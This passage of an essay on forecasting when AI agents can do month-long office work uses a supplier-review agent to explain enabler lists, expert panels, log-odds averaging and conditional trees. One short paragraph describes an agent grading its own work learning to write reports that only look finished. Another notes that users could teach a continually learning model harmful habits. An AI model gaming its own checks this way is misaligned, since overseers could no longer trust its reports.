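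Erdil expects fast progress in some areas. He expects that by next year AI will beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel and Erdil could both be right about these predictions and still disagree about whether research can speed itself up without many more chips and much more data.

Patel's change of mind is not much evidence by itself. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks many people who revised their forecasts in November were responding to information that had been available for months, and worries that some people have now overcorrected.

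### Requirements nobody listed

Karpathy worked on a project in OpenAI's early years that shows how a requirement can be missed. The project was to build an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. The agent was supposed to learn from rewards, but it clicked almost at random and hardly ever earned one. Karpathy later told Patel in an interview that the project needed the knowledge and abilities a language model gets from reading the internet. Few people planning a web-browsing agent at the time would have listed that as a requirement.

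A reader of *Timelines Forecast* made this criticism more generally, arguing that people are bad at judging which abilities a task needs, so they keep finding new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One of the forecasters replied that earlier benchmarks had been more obviously far from the goal, but accepted chess as a cautionary example. People once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess, but computers mastered it without general intelligence. People had overestimated what chess required, and therefore how much else a chess-playing computer would be able to do.

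The criticism is fair but hard to measure, because people talk about newly discovered gaps much more than about listed requirements that turned out not to matter. A "new" gap may also be an old one with a higher threshold.

The office agent's list may be missing judgment without feedback. Error recovery depends on it, because an agent that can't tell good work from bad has no reason to start a repair. Greenblatt wanted this judgment to stay reliable even when the agent is trying to score well by it. Otherwise, an agent that marks its own supplier reviews might learn to write reports that only look finished.

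Coordination became a more visible problem once agents could write large amounts of code. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes Karpathy as feeling that he was "becoming a bottleneck" in deciding what to build and how to direct his agents. The supplier review may avoid some of this problem because its purpose is clear from the start, but someone still has to decide what the agent should do when two departments want different things.

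Trust in deployment could become harder to achieve if continual learning succeeds. One prediction from the Dwarkesh Podcast is a model that changes every day as it learns from millions of work sessions. Safety checks before release would then be much weaker evidence about the model people use later, and malicious users might teach it harmful habits. A company could complete a successful three-month trial of the supplier-review agent and be using a noticeably different agent by the sixth month.

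A forecaster can make a rough allowance for omissions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent needs something missing from the list, and a 60% chance that the missing item would arrive in time. The forecaster should then multiply the forecast by 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8, which lowers the earlier 34% to 27%. Allowing for omissions but not for ways around continual learning would give 16%, which is further from 27% than the original 20%. So although the car experiment is a reason to take omissions seriously, correcting for them alone can make a forecast worse.

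### Testing a proposed requirement

It is better to examine each requirement than to rely on general allowances. The most decisive evidence against a requirement is a system that succeeded without it, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew without a powerful engine, but the system must have done the same job to the same standard. GPT-6's results in mathematics show that solving hard problems doesn't require continual learning, but they are little evidence about whether video editing does.

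Evidence can also come from how people do the job. A company could hire an experienced contractor for a single supplier review, and the contractor could do it well without having worked there before, so the job doesn't require improving from one year to the next. The contractor does learn during the month, so an agent needs some way to use in week four what it learned in week one. Notes and a long context might be enough.

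If no system has succeeded, with or without the proposed requirement, a forecaster can check whether partial success varies with it. Lorica recommends comparing an agent with an identical one whose memory is wiped between tasks. The tasks have to be ones where memory could help. *Too early for continual learning*, an older essay, suggests that an earlier generation of memory systems may have gone out of fashion because benchmarks at the time didn't require memory.

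Other weaknesses can also hide the effect of improving one requirement. Suppose an agent's learning is good enough on half of all projects and everything else is good enough on 20%, independently. The agent succeeds on 10% of projects, and improving its learning to be good enough on 90% raises its success rate only to 18%. In a trial of 50 projects with each version, that difference could easily be due to chance. A small effect today is therefore weak evidence that a requirement won't matter later.

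Forecasters also need to fix the threshold in advance. Patel's tax forecast does this well by specifying the tasks, the standard and the year. His forecast that AI will learn as "organically" as a person is much harder to judge, and he expected an early, broken version to come first. Engram's training changes a model's weights but teaches it to use notes, so one person could call it an early form of continual learning and another a way to do without it. Without an agreed threshold, they could both claim to have been right.

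For the supplier review, the evidence on the main candidates looks like this:

| Proposed requirement | Success without it | Effect on success | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning from year to year | Human contractors manage without it | Unknown for this job | Vague in most forecasts |
| Judgment without feedback | No known case of an unsupervised month-long review | Probably large, since agents handle much longer tasks when results are easy to check | Measurable if experts mark the finished work |
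| Coordination among agents | One agent could do the whole review | Unknown | Rarely stated |
| Trust in deployment | Companies already use agents under supervision | Affects use more than ability | Clear if the company sets the terms of a trial |

Judgment without feedback has the strongest case for being on the list, preferably as part of error recovery so that the forecaster doesn't count the same difficulty twice. Trust belongs on the list only if the question is when companies will let the agent work alone. If the question is when an agent could do the work, the forecaster should leave trust out, which makes the expected date earlier.

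## A procedure that uses both methods

A forecaster can estimate the chance of a capability as a whole, estimate it again from a list of enablers, and learn from the difference. The steps below apply this procedure to the supplier-review agent, using illustrative probabilities.

### Fix the target and record a first estimate

The forecaster should first write down what would count as success, because otherwise the two estimates may measure different things. Suppose the target is an agent on sale by 31 December 2029 that can do 50 month-long supplier reviews without supervision. Purchasing managers must accept at least 40 of the reviews, and each accepted review must cost less than a skilled employee's monthly pay. The date is two years later than in earlier examples because, on the trend in METR's November update, even software agents would not reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks until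 sometime between December 2027 and August 2028.

An agent that succeeds on 90% of reviews would almost certainly pass this test, and one that succeeds on 70% would pass about 8% of the time. One that succeeds on exactly 80% would pass 58% of the time, so the result can depend on chance even when the rule is clear.

To check such rules, question writers at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, looked for cases in which a question would resolve "yes" although the event they cared about had not happened, or "no" although it had (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). In the supplier review, managers could cause a false "yes" by accepting reports without reading them closely, so they should check the reports against the original contracts. Lawyers could cause a false "no" by refusing to let the agent into the purchasing database,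 so the test should use a copy of it.

The forecaster then writes down a holistic estimate before making any list. Someone who has just multiplied four probabilities will find it hard to ignore the product, so a holistic estimate made afterwards adds little information.

Extending the current trend is a good starting point for a forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters on 172 questions, 38 of which have since resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters did worse than a formula that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the formula. The formula had an advantage, though, because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

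Suppose the forecaster looks at time horizons, allows for slower progress on office work, remembers what happened to driverless cars, and writes down 65%.

### List the enablers and give each a threshold

The list needs thresholds that fit the target. If failures of memory, tool use and error recovery are independent, each ability has to work in about 93% of reviews for the agent to succeed in 80%, because 0.93³ is about 0.80.

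The forecaster should merge enablers when one implies another. An agent that repairs its errors must also notice them, so a separate 90% for noticing errors would count that requirement twice and lower the forecast by a tenth. Judgment without feedback belongs under error recovery for the same reason. The list leaves out continual learning from year to year, because human contractors manage without it, and trust, because the test measures only what the agent can do.

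| Enabler | Threshold | Chance by the end of 2029, given the enablers above it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | In 93% of reviews, the agent loses no instruction or fact that it needs later | 85% |
| Tool use | In 93% of reviews, it makes every necessary change in the email, spreadsheet and database programs | 90% |
| Error recovery | In 93% of reviews, it corrects every mistake that would lead managers to reject the work | 80% |
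| Low cost | An accepted review, including the cost of failed attempts, costs less than a month's pay | 90% |

The product is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 55%.

To estimate the third figure, the forecaster imagines that it is the end of 2029 and that agents already keep track of a month's work and operate the company's software, then estimates how likely it is that they also catch their own mistakes. The result may be very different from an estimate that doesn't assume those two abilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said that their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower if they had estimated it independently of the other steps.

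It also helps to work out what the estimates imply together. Hickman describes how Joe Carlsmith came to think his 5% estimate for an AI catastrophe by 2070 was too low. Carlsmith had given a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI, so his figures implied a 92% chance that things would go well if they did. When he imagined facing such a machine, he didn't expect to feel that confident. The office-agent figures imply that once memory arrives, there is a 65% chance of getting all three of the other enablers. A forecaster who finds this too high or too low should revise the separate estimates before going further.

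### Use expert panels with care

Forecasters can take some inputs from surveys of experts about intermediate milestones. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the largest regular survey of this kind, LEAP, which collects new forecasts every month from computer scientists, economists, other specialists and members of the public.

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts about seven possible weaknesses of AI. For each one, they forecast what percentage of the panel's experts would call it a serious limitation at the end of 2030. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives these results:

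| Possible limitation in 2030 | Median forecast | Middle half of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Hallucination, or stating falsehoods | 35% | 20–60% |
| Limited ability to generalize | 50% | 25–60% |
| Physical skills | 50% | 30–75% |
| Metacognition and continual learning | 55% | 30–70% |

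Metacognition here includes knowing what one doesn't know and correcting oneself, so it is the item closest to error recovery. The experts expected metacognition to remain a problem longer than memory would, which is a reason to give error recovery the lowest of the four estimates.

However, the forecaster can't use these percentages as the probabilities in the product. A median of 20% for memory means that the typical expert expected a fifth of the panel to consider memory a serious limitation, not that memory has an 80% chance of reaching a threshold. The experts also considered each limitation separately, although some of the more pessimistic ones wrote that the limitations were "intrinsically interlinked". A panel would be more useful for this procedure if its members estimated how likely error recovery is, given that memory has already arrived.

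Panels have also underestimated how fast AI would progress. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked participants to forecast the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

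*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives other examples. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. Yet most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far. A forecaster therefore has some reason to raise panel estimates of what agents can do, but much less reason to raise estimates of how widely companies will use them.

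AI systems can now provide estimates too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares the two on the institute's own benchmark. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. People at the institute expect gradual improvement but don't yet know how good current models are at conditional questions. For now, a model's estimate of the whole outcome probably deserves more trust than its estimate of error recovery given memory and tool use.

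### Allow for what the list leaves out

All four enablers might arrive and the agent might still fail. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that no unlisted requirement blocks success:

0.55 × 0.80 = 0.44

The agent might also succeed in some of the other 56% of cases. For example, suppliers might begin sending contracts and invoices in a standard format, which would let ordinary software catch most of the agent's mistakes. If there is a 10% chance of some such route in those cases, the total is:

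0.44 + 0.10 × 0.56 = 0.50

The forecaster should estimate the alternative routes together, because it is easy to think of many, and small chances given to each can add up to too high a total. In September 2022 Hickman listed ways Xi Jinping might stop being general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party by the end of the year, such as death, retirement or a change of title. None was likely, but together they lowered her forecast that he would keep the post to 72%, when the average on the forecasting site was 94%. Xi kept the post. Similarly, if a forecaster imagined ten routes to an office agent and gave each an independent 3% chance, the chance that at least one would work would be 26%.

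These two allowances have the least evidence behind them, but they matter as much as the enablers. Raising the first from 80% to 90%, the second from 10% to 20%, or error recovery from 80% to 90% moves the total to about 55%.

### Find out why the two answers differ

The list now gives 50%, while the holistic estimate was 65%. For the list to reach 65% with the same two allowances, the four enablers would need a joint probability of 76%, or an average of about 93% each instead of 86%. Removing the allowance for unlisted requirements would raise the total only to 60%. The forecaster must therefore be more optimistic about the enablers or the alternative routes when thinking about the whole than when thinking about the parts.

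Suppose error recovery explains most of the difference. The 65% came from a trend in software tasks that a computer can mark, while the 80% for error recovery came from cases in which agents ignored evidence of their own mistakes. The company could collect better evidence by planting errors in a dozen old supplier reviews and counting how many an agent finds.

Two people who disagree can also exchange lists of steps. The essay *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests putting your own probabilities into another person's list. If a colleague's list gives you nearly the same answer as your own, you probably disagree about the probabilities. If the answer is very different, as happened when Hickman used two decompositions of AI risk, the choice of steps is at least part of the reason.

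### Average only what is left

Once the forecaster has corrected any mistakes, some disagreement may remain. One way to combine the two figures is to average their log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, so 50% is odds of 1 and 65% is odds of about 1.86. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same as taking their geometric mean:

√(1 × 1.86) = 1.36

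Odds of 1.36 correspond to a probability of 1.36 / 2.36, or about 58%. The ordinary average is 57.5%, so the choice of average hardly matters here. It matters more for small probabilities. Hickman's two figures for AI risk, 16.1% and 1.7%, have an ordinary average of 8.9% but a log-odds average of 5.4%.

There is a theoretical case for averaging log-odds. In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2023) prove that, under certain assumptions, this gives the same result as treating other people's opinions as evidence and applying Bayes' rule. Under standard assumptions, an ordinary average can't do so except in trivial cases. Averaging log-odds also gives the same answer whether the forecaster multiplies the odds to reflect new evidence before or after combining two estimates.

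The best recent test doesn't show a practical advantage for averaging log-odds. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined forecasts from 1,121 pairs of AI forecasters on ForecastBench questions. The ordinary average had a Brier score at least as good as both members' in 66% of pairs, and the log-odds average did in 61%. With weights learned from earlier results, those figures rose to 96% and 91%. Nobody can learn such weights for office agents, because that would take hundreds of similar forecasts with known outcomes. But the weights matter little when the two estimates are this close. Giving either one twice the weight of the other produces a figure between 55% and 60%.

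These were also different models answering the same questions, while the procedure combines two estimates by one person, which probably share more errors. If the forecaster underestimates AI progress in general, as most panels have, both estimates will be too low, and so will their average.

A careless extreme estimate can dominate an average of log-odds. Combining 50% with 0.01%, for example, gives 1%. Averages of dates have a similar problem. If three people expect an agent in 12, 18 and 24 months and a fourth says 600, the mean is more than 13 years, though the median is 21 months. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, found that errors in experts' single-number forecasts are so often extreme that averaging more forecasts may not bring the result closer to a stable value. It is safer to have everyone give a probability for the same deadline.

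Averaging is reasonable when both estimates are about the same target, use partly different evidence, and still differ after the forecaster has looked for mistakes. It makes no sense when one estimate is wrong. For example, if the 65% turns out to be for an agent whose work an employee checks every evening, the forecaster should replace it with a new estimate for an unsupervised agent. If an easy test could resolve the disagreement, such as planting errors in old reviews, running it is better than averaging.

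In a third case, the two figures describe different possible worlds, such as one with fast progress and one with slow. The forecaster should then average them, weighting each by the probability of its world.

### Choose what to watch

Forecasters also need to know which future observations should change their minds. The institute developed *conditional trees* for this purpose. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would change the probability of some final outcome, with an estimate of how much each event would raise or lower it.

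McCaslin and colleagues tested the method between May 2022 and October 2023 by applying it to whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would substantially change that forecast. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how they would revise their extinction forecasts if it did or didn't happen.

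The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's *value of information*, which is how much its answer would change a person's forecast on average. A question about a shocking event has a low value if the event almost certainly won't happen. They compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Even so, the best of the 13 was expected to remove only about 6% of the uncertainty about extinction.

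The evidence is limited because only eight raters took part, and they spent no more than a minute on each question. The scores also measure how much people expect to change their minds, and nobody can check whether they will until the events happen or fail to happen. The full process is expensive, and the researchers recommend writing only one or two questions per interview.

A forecaster can use the idea without the interviews. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the leading companies will stop selling agents by the end of 2027, which would cut the list-based forecast from 50% to 10%. Learning whether this happens would change the forecast by less than two percentage points on average, because it probably won't happen. Now suppose there is a 40% chance that by the same date an agent will find nine in ten errors planted in old supplier reviews. If success would raise the forecast to 65% and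 failure would lower it to 40%, the average change is 12 points, so the second event is much more useful to track.

The forecaster should name at least one such observation for each part of the calculation. For memory, it could be how often agents in their fourth week follow an instruction given in the first, and for cost, the price of an accepted review. If agents fail a trial for a reason that isn't on the list, that would lower the 80% allowance for unlisted requirements, and if they succeed without a listed enabler, that would raise the allowance for alternative routes. A change in how fast time horizons grow on ordinary office work should mainly affect the holistic estimate.

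### Update when an enabler arrives or stalls

Suppose agents reach the memory threshold. The forecaster replaces 85% with 100% but doesn't automatically raise the other three estimates, since they were already conditional on memory arriving by the end of 2029. If it arrives in early 2027, however, the forecaster may want to raise them as well, because they allowed for a later arrival.

The table shows some possible revisions. The estimates are for memory, tool use, error recovery and low cost, in that order. The allowances for unlisted requirements and other routes stay the same.

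| What happens | Revised estimates | All four enablers | List-based forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 85, 90, 80, 90% | 55% | 50% |
| Memory arrives | 100, 90, 80, 90% | 65% | 57% |
| Memory arrives unusually early | 100, 90, 85, 95% | 73% | 62% |
| Only error recovery stalls | 85, 90, 50, 90% | 34% | 35% |
| Error recovery stalls because AI progress has slowed | 75, 85, 50, 85% | 27% | 30% |

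The rise from 50% to 57% doesn't measure how much a manager would gain by paying for better memory. In Alexander's election example, the economy may tend to be bad after one party wins because a bad economy helped it win. Similarly, agents with good memory may be more likely to succeed partly because faster AI progress leads to both good memory and success, and a company can't get that progress by installing a better note-taking system.

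If progress on error recovery stalls, the forecaster needs to find out why. If laboratories have neglected the problem, they may move people to it once it becomes the obvious obstacle, so lowering the estimate from 80% to 50% may be too large a change. If they have tried hard and failed, that change may be too small. If training in general has stopped producing gains, the forecaster should lower the other estimates too.

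The forecaster should also recheck the holistic estimate. Suppose software time horizons keep growing during the stall, so the forecaster leaves the holistic estimate at 65%. Averaging it with the new 35% in log-odds gives 50%. But growth on software tasks is weak evidence about error recovery in office work. If the forecaster lowers the holistic estimate to 45% for this reason, the average is 40%.
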